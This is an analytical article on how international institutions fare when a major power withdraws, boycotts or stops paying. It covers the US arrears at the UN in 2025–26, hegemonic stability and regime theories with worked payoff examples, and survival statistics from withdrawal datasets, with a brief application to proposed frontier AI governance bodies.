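# Resilience of international institutions to withdrawal by major powers

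## What an institution loses when a major power leaves

International institutions are the arrangements through which states settle common rules and share the cost of common work, from carrying foreign mail to inspecting nuclear plants. None of them can force a member to stay. Over the past century major powers, meaning states whose money, arms, market or technology an institution cannot easily replace, have left institutions, boycotted them, refused to join them and stopped paying for them. Occasionally the other members have expelled one. Most of the institutions survived, but an institution can keep its headquarters, staff and annual meeting long after it has stopped doing the job that states created it for. How well an institution withstands a withdrawal depends a good deal on what the departing state takes with it.

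### Organizations, treaties and regimes

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. A signature is rarely enough to bind a state. Its government must also ratify the treaty, which means confirming its consent after getting any approval its constitution requires. Many treaties enter into force only when enough states have ratified them.

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) defines an international organization as a treaty-based body with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. A regime is a looser set of rules, norms and procedures that govern one issue among states, with or without an organization. The regime against the spread of nuclear weapons, for instance, includes a 1968 treaty, an agency in Vienna whose inspectors check civilian nuclear material, and export guidelines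 that supplier states agreed on without a treaty. A state can leave one of these and stay in the others.

Members of an international institution get a vote, take on obligations and usually pay dues. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?* explains how the largest such institution, the United Nations (UN), sets its dues. Article 17 of the UN Charter obliges all 193 members to pay these dues, known as assessed contributions. Every three years the General Assembly, where each member has one vote, resets members' shares according to national income, income per head and debt. No member's share of the regular budget, which funds day-to-day operations, may exceed 22%. The United States has the maximum share, down from nearly 40% in the UN's early years. China has the next largest share at 20%, followed by Japan at 6.9% and Germany at 5.6%.

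Some of the UN's best-known humanitarian bodies, such as the World Food Programme, depend on voluntary contributions, which are gifts on top of the dues. A donor can stop giving without breaking any obligation, so a body that relies on gifts can lose a major power's support without warning.

Most organizations require six months to a year's notice before a member formally leaves, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas advise the remaining members not to treat the announcement as final. The remaining members can use the notice period to rewrite the budget, while the departing member can use it to bargain. In 2018, the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, obtained lower costs and withdrew the threat before the notice period ended.

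### Forms of exit

Strictly, withdrawal is a member's formal, voluntary ending of its membership or treaty obligations. In 2025 the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's body for education, science and culture, effective 31 December 2026, and in January 2026 it ordered its withdrawal from another 66 bodies. In a boycott, a state remains a member but stops attending, as the Soviet Union did in the UN Security Council for part of 1950. A state that refuses to ratify a treaty never becomes a party to it. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate voted it down in 1999, and the treaty has never entered into force.

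The other members decide whether to expel a state or, as a milder measure, suspend it. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Council of the Baltic Sea States and the UN World Tourism Organization suspended Russia.

A state can also obstruct an institution while remaining a member. The United States has for years blocked the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body while remaining a member in good legal standing. The body has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019. Obstruction can disable a function more completely than departure would, because the obstructing state keeps its vote.

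The remaining case is the funding stop, in which a member keeps its seat but stops paying. The UN's regular budget in 2025 and 2026 is an unusually well-documented example.

### A member that stays without paying

The United States paid nothing toward the United Nations' regular budget in 2025. In *Written Testimony of Peter Yeo, President of the Better World Campaign*, Yeo (2026), whose American advocacy group favors funding the UN, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that unpaid American dues had passed $2 billion and made up 95% of all arrears. Both figures are defensible, but they apply to different dates. According to the Associated Press' *US pays about $160 million of the nearly $4 billion it owes*, the United States owed the regular budget $2.196 billion in February 2026, including $767 million billed for 2026. The older debt was therefore about $1.43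 billion, or 91% of the total 2025 arrears of about $1.57 billion given in a United Nations summary of a budget debate. Yeo's 95% probably rests on the American debt of $1.5 billion that United Nations officials had reported in the autumn of 2025.

The share also moves with the calendar, as the unpaid regular-budget dues at four dates show.

| Date | All members | United States | US share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
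| End of September 2025 | $1.87bn | $1.50bn | 80% |
| End of 2025 | $1.57bn | $1.43bn | 91% |
| End of April 2026 | $2.8bn | $2.04bn | 73% |
| Autumn 2026 | $1.46bn | $1.31bn | 90% |

Other members eventually pay their bills. China owed $429 million in April 2026 and had settled its bill for the year by September. Once the late payments are in, the United States owes nearly all of what is still unpaid.

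The United States resumed payments in 2026, with about $160 million in February and $725 million in September. The total was slightly more than one year's dues, so the old debt shrank by only about $120 million. In October an Indian delegate complained to the General Assembly's budget committee that one member still owed over 90% of the arrears (The New Indian Express, *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026*, 2026). With peacekeeping included, the American debt was still over $4 billion, though the US government puts the total much lower. Some of the shortfall predates the present dispute. A 1994 law caps American payments at 25% of the peacekeeping budget, while the UN assesses the country at about 26%, and the difference adds to the debt every year.

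The UN kept operating, but with less money and fewer people. The General Assembly cut the regular budget for 2026 by $270 million, to $3.45 billion, and eliminated 2,900 posts. Peacekeeping missions lost a quarter of their personnel, more than 13,000 people in uniform. According to Yeo's testimony, the mission in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo shrank from nearly 10,500 troops at the start of 2025 to just over 8,100. The Secretary-General reported that the mission would need another 1,500 to 2,500 troops, roughly the number it had lost, to monitor the ceasefire there in full. The United States voted in December 2025 to renew the mission's mandate.

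Washington wanted a smaller UN, among other things, so not all of this should be counted as damage. In a Reuters report reprinted by Hiru News, a State Department official called the budget cut a historic reform. The same report mentions American conditions for releasing money, including further savings and steps against Chinese influence. The UN's spokesman replied that dues are treaty obligations and cannot carry conditions, according to China Daily's *UN tells US assessed dues are not up for negotiation* (2026), but in practice the US attached them. Withholding funds gives a major power much of the leverage of a threat to leave while letting it keep its seat.

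An old accounting rule made the shortage worse. For 75 years the UN had to credit unspent money back to its members at the end of each budget period, even to members in arrears. The unspent amount included contributions that had never arrived, so the UN gave credit for cash it did not have. On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, and the UN now returns only money it holds. Without the change, the UN would have had to give up $420 million of its regular budget in January 2027, its controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, explained in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). The episode matters beyond the UN because it shows how rules that assume members will pay can turn one member's default into a threat to an institution's whole budget.

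Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member whose arrears exceed two years' dues loses its vote in the General Assembly, although grace periods are possible. KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*, a Reuters report from August 2026, quotes a former UN official, Eugene Chen, who expected the United States to lose its vote in January 2027 unless it paid more. Article 19 does not affect voting in the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

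### Money, legitimacy, expertise and coverage

Throughout this, the United States withheld only money. When a major power leaves, an institution can also lose legitimacy, the expertise and assets that the power supplied, and coverage of that power's conduct.

Legitimacy, the general belief that a body's decisions deserve obedience, weakens when the strongest state exempts itself. Even a halt in that state's funding can weaken it somewhat. In September 2025, when the Security Council debated an American draft resolution for a force against Haiti's gangs, China's delegation cited unpaid American commitments as a reason to doubt that the force was viable.

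A state provides expertise and assets in kind, such as scientists, laboratories, satellites or experienced people for senior posts. An institution can buy some of this, but slowly. Another power may also step in, including by filling senior posts. Between 2017 and 2021, while the United States was pulling back from parts of the UN, candidates with Chinese backing came to lead four of the 15 UN specialized agencies. Yeo treats this as a consequence of the American retreat, which is plausible, though the timing alone does not establish it.

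Coverage, the share of the regulated activity that lies within an institution's reach, behaves differently from money. Suppose that one member pays 22% of an organization's budget and produces 22% of the pollution that the organization regulates. If that member leaves, the others, who paid the remaining 78%, must each pay 28% more (22/78) to replace its contribution. On the UN's scale, Germany's share would rise from 5.6% to 7.2%. China's would rise from 20% to 25.6%, above the 22% ceiling, so the members would have to change a rule as well as find the money. That would be unpleasant but feasible, and it would restore the organization's full budget.

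If the rules require every member to halve its pollution, the total falls from 100 to 50 when everyone belongs. With the leaver outside, the others fall from 78 to 39, the leaver stays at 22, and the total is 61. The others could still bring the total down to 50 by cutting 64% instead of half, if their voters will accept that for the benefit of a state that is cutting nothing. But they cannot bring the leaver's 22 back under the rules, and it would remain even if they stopped polluting altogether. If factories then move to the leaver's territory to avoid the stricter rules, coverage drops below 78%.

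A withdrawal does less damage to an institution that limits pollution, because only the total matters and extra cuts in one place can make up for a shortfall in another. When a single actor outside the rules can cause all the harm, as with the release of a dangerous pathogen, the remaining members can't compensate by restraining themselves further. A 22% gap in coverage may then defeat most of the institution's purpose.

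The form of an exit therefore matters as much as the size of the state. A member that stops paying is still bound by the rules. If a state refuses to ratify a treaty, the treaty does not govern its conduct, though the state may never have owed any money. When members expel a state, they choose to stop applying the rules to it, usually for the sake of legitimacy.

### Death, decay and survival without effect

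An organization dies when it dissolves, falls below three members or stops meeting for ten years. Death appeals to researchers because it is easy to date and count, but it seldom follows a withdrawal. Decay, in which the institution continues but loses members, money, compliance or meetings, is more common and harder to measure. In 2025, for example, the UN brought a quarter of its peacekeepers home.

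An institution may also survive but have no effect on the problem it exists to solve. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva still has its members and meets every year, but it has produced no treaty since the test-ban negotiations of 1996. The rule that every member must agree was enough to cause this, without any great power leaving. Counting the organizations that have dissolved or the members that have left would miss this kind of failure. Such counts can also miss improvements, because a withdrawal may help an institution. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that states which withdraw have often drifted far from the other members' preferences, so those who remain may find it easier to agree, and a smaller body may get more done.

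These distinctions matter for proposed institutions to govern frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time. Some proposals envisage a central agency, a single treaty-based organization that would write safety rules, inspect the companies and data centers that train such models, and report violations. The alternative is a network of bodies with some deliberate overlap, in which one might assess the science, another test models, and another track advanced chips. Few states host the leading developers and the compute they need (processing power, chiefly specialized chips), so one departure could remove a large part of either system's coverage. No AI agency has yet lost a great power, so there is only indirect evidence on whether a departure would be fatal to a central agency and whether a network would lose less. This evidence consists of theories about whether cooperation needs a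 dominant state, statistics on organizations that members have left, histories of particular exits since the League of Nations, studies of issues that several overlapping institutions govern, and measurements of who holds frontier AI.

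## Theories of whether cooperation needs a dominant state

In August 1971 the United States broke the rules of the Bretton Woods system, the monetary arrangement it had led since the Second World War. Within a few years economists and political scientists were arguing over whether international cooperation depends on a single dominant state, or hegemon. Most of their theories concern a hegemon that grows weaker. A state that withdraws from an institution may not have weakened at all, so the theories need some adjusting before they apply to withdrawal.

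### Hegemonic stability theory

In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger blamed the length and depth of the Great Depression on the lack of a leader, since Britain was no longer able to stabilize the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. According to Cohen's *A Really Big Question* (2008), Kindleberger thought a stabilizer should keep its market open to imports, lend abroad during downturns, and supply cash in a crisis.

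Kindleberger (1988), in *The 1930s and the 1980s*, described how financial failures spread in 1931 from Austria to Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States while nobody supplied the cash to stop them. The Bank for International Settlements, founded the year before, tried to raise loans for Austria but was too small. The Bank of England said Britain was too weak to lend more, and France and the United States did not yet see the crisis as their responsibility. The United States had also raised its tariffs in 1930, and more than forty countries retaliated. Kindleberger concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer."

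The case for a single stabilizer rests on the concept of a public good, which benefits every state whether or not it contributes, and which one state can enjoy without leaving less for the others. A stable world economy is roughly such a good. Each government is therefore tempted to free ride, or benefit while others contribute, but if every government does so, the good is not provided.

A collective good can still be provided if one state is large enough to gain from paying for it alone. Suppose that five states, A to E, would gain 40, 25, 18, 12 and 5 a year from a good that costs 35 a year. Only state A has reason to pay the whole bill, since it would still come out 5 ahead. Keohane (1982) made the general point in *The Demand for International Regimes* that actors that are large relative to the group have more incentive both to provide a collective good themselves and to organize others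 to provide it. On this theory, the good disappears if A stops paying.

The political scientists Stephen Krasner and Robert Gilpin added that a hegemon can use coercion instead of generosity. It can threaten to cut off trade or investment until others pay their share, or force markets open because openness suits its own security. Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, argued that world trade is likely to be most open when one state dominates, and thought that a century and a half of trade data largely supported this. But Keohane (1997), in *Problematic Lucidity*, counted only half of Krasner's six cases in the theory's favor.

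Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) argues, in Cohen's summary, that the strongest states build an international order that serves their interests. When power shifts, rising states try to change that order for as long as they gain more than they lose by doing so. Gilpin's theory suggests that a hegemon's decline will bring a challenger with different rules, rather than the absence of leadership that Kindleberger feared.

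The theory has come back into use since the American retreat of 2025. *League of Nations Redux?* (Patrick 2025) sets out three conditions that its adherents consider necessary for a stable order: a preponderant power, a commitment by that power to liberal principles, and other states willing to follow it. Patrick finds none of them met today. But he grants that the United States remains mighty, which makes its position now more like its own in 1931 than Britain's. A government that could still support such an order but chooses not to may reverse that choice, or a later government may.

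### How many states are enough

The good in the five-state example does not need a single payer. If A withdraws, B and C together gain 43 from a good that costs 35, so the two of them could pay for it and still benefit. This possibility is central to Duncan Snidal's critique, *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985). Political scientists use the term k-group for the smallest group whose members would gain by supplying the good themselves, even if every other state rode free. The number of states in the group is k, which is one when there is a hegemon.

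The table gives the smallest group for the same five states at three different costs. After leaving, A still benefits from the good but contributes nothing.

| Yearly cost of the good | Smallest group with A inside | Smallest group after A leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 35 | 1 state (A) | 2 states (B with C or D) |
| 50 | 2 states (A with B, C or D) | 3 states (B, C and D) |
| 70 | 3 states (A and B with C or D) | None: the four gain only 60 in all |

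If the good costs 35, A's exit changes little except who pays. At 50, the remaining states can still provide it, but only narrowly. B, C and D gain 55 between them, which leaves a margof 5, compared with 15 when A and B paid. While A was a member, any one state could leave and the others could still cover the cost. Without A, the good depends on B, C and D all paying. If D stops, for example, B, C and E gain only 48 between them, which is not enough. At 70, the remaining states can't cover the cost however well they cooperate.

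They can of course buy less of it and accept smaller benefits, as the UN's members did when American dues stopped arriving in 2025.

Snidal's argument was about a hegemon's decline, which he suggested could leave everyone better off. When a hegemon declines, part of its share of the world economy passes to other states, which then have a larger stake in the good and more ability to pay for it. When state A withdraws, it keeps its wealth, so B, C and D have no more reason to pay than before. They have less if the good also depends on A's own conduct. Suppose that the good costs 50 and that A's absence makes it worth a fifth less to everyone else. The four remaining states then gain 48 instead of 60, so a fairly modest loss of coverage is enough to prevent any group of them from profitably supplying the good.

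Three states may fail to act together even when all would gain from it, because each may hold out in the hope that the others will contribute more. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, accepted Snidal's conclusion that cooperation can survive a hegemon's decline, but called his defense of it ill-founded and built a different model to support the conclusion.

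### When the remaining states keep paying

The problem is easiest to see with two remaining powers, X and Y. Each can pay 6 toward a good, and each payment gives X and Y a benefit of 4 each. If both pay, each receives 8, a net gain of 2. If only X pays, X loses 2 and Y gains 4. Each cell below lists X's result first.

| | Y pays | Y does not pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **X pays** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
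| **X does not pay** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

X does better by 2 if it does not pay, whatever Y does, and the same is true for Y. In a single round, then, neither pays and both get nothing, although each would have had 2 if both had paid. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

Now suppose that a state which fails to pay loses 3 elsewhere, because other governments trust it less or retaliate on another issue.

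| | Y pays | Y does not pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **X pays** | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| **X does not pay** | 1, −2 | −3, −3 |

Paying is now the better choice for X whatever Y does, so cooperation survives without anyone becoming more generous. Any penalty above 2 has this effect. Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) illustrates the point with two prisoners who belong to the Mafia. The district attorney offers each a reward for confessing, but a prisoner who confesses can expect to be murdered, so both stay silent.

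When states deal with each other repeatedly, the threat of losing future cooperation can deter cheating as a penalty would. In the first table, a state that stops paying gains an extra 2 this year. If the other state then stops for good, the cheat loses 2 in every later year. Cheating therefore leaves a government worse off if it values a gain next year at more than half of the same gain this year. The threat works only if each government can see whether the other has paid, and if enough of them expect to deal with each other for a long time.

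Keohane replies to hegemonic stability theory that international regimes help create these conditions. He accepts that American power did much to found the postwar economic institutions, but argues that they need not decay as fast as that power, because a regime is easier to maintain than to create.

One of several reasons he gives is that regimes provide information. A buyer of a used car worries that the seller knows about faults the buyer cannot see, and may refuse a deal that would have suited both. Governments have the same worry about each other's promises. A regime gives them standards for judging a partner's record, a secretariat that supplies the same facts to all members, and officials who know their counterparts well enough to learn what they are likely to do.

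Another is transaction costs, the time and trouble of reaching a bargain. With a standing forum and agreed principles, members do not have to start over with each new question, and they can trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another. Such links also discourage cheating. Keohane imagines a member of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty, where nut and bolt makers want import quotas. The government refuses because breaking the rules would make it harder for the country to sell semiconductors abroad.

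The cost of founding an institution also helps it survive. If an institution would cost 100 to establish and 10 a year to run, and would bring its members 12 a year, it would take fifty years to repay the initial cost, and few governments would found it. Once it exists, the 100 cannot be recovered, and keeping the institution leaves its members 2 better off every year. Members may therefore keep an institution that none of them would choose to build today. For the same reason, an institution that collapses may be impossible to rebuild.

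It is unclear how much of this applies when a major power withdraws. Keohane's main evidence was that monetary and trade institutions outlived American dominance, but the United States remained a member throughout. Keohane thought that a few strong states could together do a hegemon's work, and Bailin (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, argues that a group of great powers replaced the United States as hegemon in the mid-1970s, but that group included the United States. Cohen adds that American power had not fallen nearly as much as everyone in the debate assumed. If so, the institutions' survival is weak evidence that they could do without it.

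In the payoff tables, the effect of a hegemon's exit depends on who punishes cheating. If the hegemon would have imposed half of the penalty, its exit cuts the penalty from 3 to 1.5, which is below the threshold of 2, and the remaining members are back in the prisoners' dilemma. If the remaining members were already punishing each other without the hegemon's help, the penalty stays at 3. A regime also loses much of its information about the state that leaves. Keohane predicted only a long lag between the loss of a hegemon and the disruption of its regimes. Kindleberger was more cautious, and in 1988 described the idea that habits of cooperation might form a lasting regime as a hope.

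The benefits of membership give a great power some reason not to leave, and many of them are available only to members, so they are not public goods. Only members of the International Energy Agency can draw on its emergency oil-sharing scheme, and only members of the International Monetary Fund can borrow from it. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, lists the public-goods premise among three assumptions of hegemonic stability theory that critics had challenged. Where members can exclude a state that does not contribute, free riding is less of a problem and a state loses more by leaving, though one that never expects to need a loan loses little by giving up the right to borrow.

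### What kind of problem the institution solves

In the problems described so far, every state gains by letting others do the work. Some institutions deal with an easier kind, called a coordination problem, in which every state benefits from doing things the same way and none gains by deviating. Addressing mail and assigning radio frequencies are largely coordination problems. Keohane points out that states in this situation have no motive to hide what they want, and it may matter little which standard they pick.

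Leaving a common standard hurts the state that leaves, so nobody has to organize a punishment. Suppose that five states, A to E, have economies of size 40, 25, 18, 12 and 5, and that a standard's value to each state is the combined size of the other economies that use it. If A adopts its own standard, it loses partners worth 60, while each of the others loses a partner worth 40.

Very large leavers are an exception. With A gone, B has partners worth 35 but would have partners worth 40 if it switched to A's standard, so it will be tempted to follow unless switching costs it more than 5. If B moved, C would have partners worth 17 by staying and 65 by moving, so the rest would probably go too. The institution would lose its members, which would go on coordinating under A's rules.

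An institution that limits dangerous or harmful conduct requires each member to give up something it would rather do. A state that leaves regains its freedom and still benefits from the others' restraint. Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) argues in *After Exit* that a hegemon can remain relevant to a problem after leaving the institution that deals with it, for example because it owns nuclear weapons or emits much of the world's carbon. Its continued relevance reduces what another state would gain by taking the lead. The departed power may also press weaker states to leave.

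The damage from one state being outside an institution depends on how the members' efforts combine. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes goods that depend on total effort, on the best single effort and on the weakest link.

With total effort, contributions add up, as they do in cutting pollution, so the others can partly make up for a departure.

Some goods can be provided by a single state. If an asteroid is heading for the Earth, only one state needs to deflect it, and the efforts of states that cannot reach it don't help. Losing the only capable state would be a disaster for the institution, but not necessarily for the world, since that state would still have every reason to deflect the asteroid by itself. The danger is greater when the capable state has less at stake. Keohane gives the example of research-sharing schemes, which weak states are keen to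 join because they have much to gain and little to contribute, but which fail without the strong states.

The country that does the least determines how much of a weakest-link good everyone gets. Smallpox, for example, could not be eradicated until the last natural outbreak ended, in Somalia in 1977, however thoroughly richer countries had vaccinated their people. A small, poor state can spoil such a good as completely as a great power can, but other countries can usually pay for the poor state's vaccinations or put pressure on its government. Neither works well on a great power that has decided to stay out.

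Many institutions deal with more than one of these problems. A health agency may coordinate the naming of diseases, pool money for vaccines and try to persuade every country to report outbreaks. A great power's exit could leave the naming unaffected, shrink the vaccine fund and create a gap in outbreak reporting.

### What each theory predicts after an exit

The theories disagree enough for evidence to tell them apart, at least roughly.

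| Theory | What should follow a great power's exit | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kindleberger's stabilizer | Money and compliance fall, free riding spreads, and no group of states fills the gap | Several smaller powers sustain the work for years |
| Gilpin's rising challenger | The next strongest state takes over and rewrites the rules | A new leader keeps the old rules although it could profit from changing them |
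| Regimes that outlast their founders (Keohane) | Established institutions weaken slowly, if at all | A long-established institution collapses quickly although its members still want what it does |
| Snidal's smallest group | The work continues where the gains of a few remaining states exceed its cost | Such a group exists and still lets the work lapse |
| Coordination against limits on conduct | Leavers return to common standards, or keep following them; limits on conduct lose their hold | Great powers abandon common standards at no cost, or keep to limits they have renounced |

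Heinkelmann-Wild combines several of these ideas. He expects an institution to be more resilient when more powerful states remain in it, and when it has precise rules, an independent staff and legitimacy of its own. He expects it to be less resilient when the hegemon is still needed to solve the problem. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) give reasons to doubt that the average withdrawal kills an organization. One is that the remaining members agree more closely, and another is that they and the staff can usually cover for one absent state.

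Theories are much less useful for predicting whether a state that could take over will choose to. Heinkelmann-Wild lists good reasons for a second-rank power to step in, including its continuing interest in the institution's work, more influence over the rules and some prestige. But France and the United States had strong reasons to act in 1931 and did not. Outsiders also cannot easily work out the smallest group of states sufficient to sustain a real institution, because governments seldom reveal, and may not know, what membership is worth to them.

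The theories support opposite predictions about the effect of several exits, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe both. Each departure leaves fewer states to share the costs, which could lead another to leave. But a smaller group may find it easier to agree and to notice who is not paying. Either could happen in the five-state example, depending on whether the good costs 35 or 50.

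## Statistical studies of institutions after a withdrawal

International organizations die fairly often. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that more than a third of those that existed between 1815 and 2015 had died, though successors took over the work of many. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, who do not count a merger or a handover to a successor as a death, find 136 deaths among 532 organizations between 1909 and 2014, or about a quarter. In an average year, 0.7% of existing organizations died, and any effect of withdrawal has to be measured against that rate.

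Small, young organizations with broad mandates are the most likely to die, according to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, and Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra found that a large secretariat offers some protection. In von Borzyskowski and Vabulas' data, technical and scientific organizations die at about half the rate of economic ones, which fits the theory that coordination problems are easier to solve. Withdrawal plays a small part in these deaths, since only 7% of them came after any member had left, and only 13% of withdrawals were ever followed by a death.

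### Withdrawals in general

States announced 334 withdrawals between 1913 and 2014. Some were from the same organization in the same year, so the 334 withdrawals affected 252 organization-years (one organization in one year). Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas dated each withdrawal by its announcement, because other members can start reacting then. They also excluded two organizations so small that the withdrawals counted as the organization's death. One was the Central Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance that ended in 1979 when Iran, Pakistan and Turkey left.

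They then used a Cox model, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Whenever an organization dies, the model compares it with others still alive at the same age, and estimates whether a withdrawal in the previous year was more common among those that died. It adjusts for region, mandate, size and the world wars. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the resulting coefficient gives the hazard ratio, the factor by which an event multiplies the yearly risk of death (1 means no effect).

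The table shows the published coefficients as hazard ratios, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Event in the previous year | Coefficient | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any member left | 0.455 | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6.4 |
| Each additional member that left | 0.264 | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.5 |
| A founding member left | 1.664 | 5.3 | 1.4 to 19.6 |
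| An economically powerful member left | −36.989 | Practically 0 | Not meaningful |

The exit of an average member has no statistically significant effect on an organization's risk of dying, but the confidence interval runs from less than half the normal risk to more than six times it. Deaths are so rare that, if exits made no difference, fewer than two would be expected within a year of those 252 organization-years, which is too few to measure a moderate effect. Excluding American exits or commodity organizations changed the results little, and longer periods gave mostly similar results. This is reasonable evidence that one departure does not usually bring an organization down, but it does not show that an ordinary departure is harmless.

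A founder's exit multiplies an organization's risk of dying in the following year by about 5.3. That would raise the average risk from 0.7% to 3.7%, so about 96 organizations in 100 would survive the year. The estimate probably rests on only about three deaths, because at the average rate we would expect about 0.5 deaths within a year of the 74 founder exits in the data, and 5.3 times that is about 2.7.

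The founder result is also fragile, because it was no longer significant when the authors dated exits by the year they took effect. They suggest that members had adapted to the loss by then, which is possible, but an estimate based on so few deaths could easily shift by chance.

It is also unclear whether the founders' departures caused these organizations to end. The Common Afro-Malagasy Economic Organization, a group of former French colonies, lost one founder in 1965 and three more in 1974, and ended in 1985. Its members had been quarreling over relations with France and the organization's purpose. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think these disputes led to both the withdrawals and the organization's end.

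### When the member that leaves is powerful

The result for exits by economically powerful members looks like the strongest in the study. Taken literally, the coefficient of −36.989 means that such an exit divides an organization's risk of death by more than ten quadrillion. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call the finding surprising and conclude that a powerful member's exit seems to help an organization survive.

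The coefficient of −36.989 almost certainly means that no organization died in the year after a powerful member left. Software fits a Cox model by searching for the coefficient that best matches the data. If there were no deaths in that window, the best match is a hazard ratio of zero, which corresponds to a coefficient of minus infinity, so the search stops at some large negative number. Even one death would have produced an ordinary coefficient.

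That is not very surprising, because the data contain just 100 exits by powerful states. At the average rate of 0.7%, the expected number of deaths in the following year is 0.7, and the chance of seeing none is about 50% (0.993 to the power of 100). If powerful exits tripled the risk, the chance of seeing none would still be 12%. The study therefore does not show that these exits have a protective effect, and it cannot rule out a substantial harmful one. Great powers are often also founders, and when they are, the two results, read literally, imply opposite outcomes for the same exit.

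The longer record, which is more informative, includes 51 organizations that powerful members left. Of these, 44 survived, five eventually died, and the other two are probably the ones whose final years are missing from the data. The International Tin Council, one of the 51, died in 1990, eight years after the United States and Brazil declined to sign its new treaty. Five to seven deaths is a rate of 10% to 14%, well below the rate of a quarter for all organizations. But this comparison makes organizations that lost a powerful member look more resilient than they are, because it leaves out those that died before a powerful member could leave. The definition of a powerful state is also loose. It covers the top fifth of economies and the three largest in any organization, so a mid-sized economy can qualify in a small organization.

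Three of the five institutions that died were commodity organizations, which tried to manage the supply or price of a raw material. Australia mined 30% of the world's bauxite, the ore of aluminum, when it announced in 1991 that it would leave the International Bauxite Association. Other important members left too, money ran short, and the association dissolved. Governments were losing faith in managed commodity markets at the time, so Australia's exit was not the only cause. But a producers' group has little power over a market when its largest producer is outside. The same concern arose in 1986, when the United States, which bought a quarter of the world's coffee imports, considered leaving the International Coffee Organization. Australia's 30% is the largest share of a regulated activity that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report for any leaver, so their study provides little evidence about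 institutions in which one member accounts for most of the activity.

An organization's survival can also hide changes in what it does. In 1995 the United States announced that it would leave the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which lost a quarter of its budget. UNIDO cut staff and restructured. Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland pledged extra money. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count this as members banding together.

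A survival model counts UNIDO as surviving throughout, but its later history was less favorable. In an interview with Louis (2025), in *Multilateralism without the United States*, Heinkelmann-Wild said that many other Western powers also stopped contributing or left. China gradually paid more, gained influence, and used the organization to lend UN respectability to its Belt and Road infrastructure program. Heinkelmann-Wild added that UNIDO's new German leadership had recently reduced that influence.

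### American exits since 1945

Heinkelmann-Wild's ExitUS dataset comes closer to measuring decay. The 2021 version contains 115 cases between 1945 and 2020 in which the United States ended its support for an institution. The institutions include agreements as well as organizations, and the cases include formal withdrawals, refusals to ratify a signed treaty, and complete funding stops.

For each case, he compared the ten years before the exit with the ten years after it, or as many as were available. He looked at whether other states remained members, kept up their commitment, and continued to meet. In an organization, commitment meant filling the budget gap left by the United States, and in an agreement it meant not publicly rejecting the rules. He counted an institution as resilient if all three measures held steady or improved, and as decaying if any of them declined.

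By this standard, 75 institutions (65%) were resilient and 40 decayed. Organizations were resilient more often than agreements, at 40 of 50 (80%) compared with 36 of 65 (55%). Those subtotals add up to 76 resilient institutions, as do the subtotals for the Cold War and later years, so one case seems to have been miscounted, though this makes no practical difference.

The difference between organizations and agreements fits Keohane's argument that a secretariat and established procedures help cooperation last. An agreement without a secretariat has no staff whose jobs depend on its survival. But withdrawal also affected the two groups differently, since only organizations had a budget shortfall to cover.

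Heinkelmann-Wild then estimated how four characteristics changed the probability of resilience, with other factors held constant.

| Characteristic | Change in probability of resilience |
| --- | --- |
| Higher institutionalization (precise rules, a large independent staff, monitoring, enforcement) | +38 percentage points |
| A connection with human rights | +28 points |
| Each additional power among the remaining members | +2.5 points |
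| The United States remains indispensable or works against the institution | −29 points |

The rows are not directly comparable. The 38 points are for a one-unit change in an index of institutional features that probably runs from zero to one. If so, one unit is the difference between having none of the features and having all of them, a much bigger change than adding one member.

His "powers" are states with large military, economic and human resources that do not depend heavily on trade with the United States. In recent years they have mostly been G20 members. Dividing 29.2 by 2.49 suggests that an institution would need about 12 more powers to offset American indispensability. Few institutions could add that many, because the G20 has only 18 member countries besides the United States, and an institution that already includes at least seven of them has at most 11 G20 members left to add.

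The estimate is also very imprecise, with the number needed ranging from about 6 to about 100 across the 95% interval for each power's effect. The calculation treats powers as interchangeable, although an agreement to limit nuclear weapons gains little from members that have none.

### Measuring whether the United States was indispensable

The indispensability variable may partly measure the outcome it is supposed to explain. Heinkelmann-Wild coded it from newspapers, think tank reports and academic studies. He counted the United States as relevant if these sources broadly described cooperation without it as not worthwhile, or if the United States undermined the institution from outside or threatened to. Such sources often appear after an exit, and writers are more likely to say that an institution could never have worked without the United States if it has already collapsed. Indispensability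 will then appear to lead to decay in the statistics.

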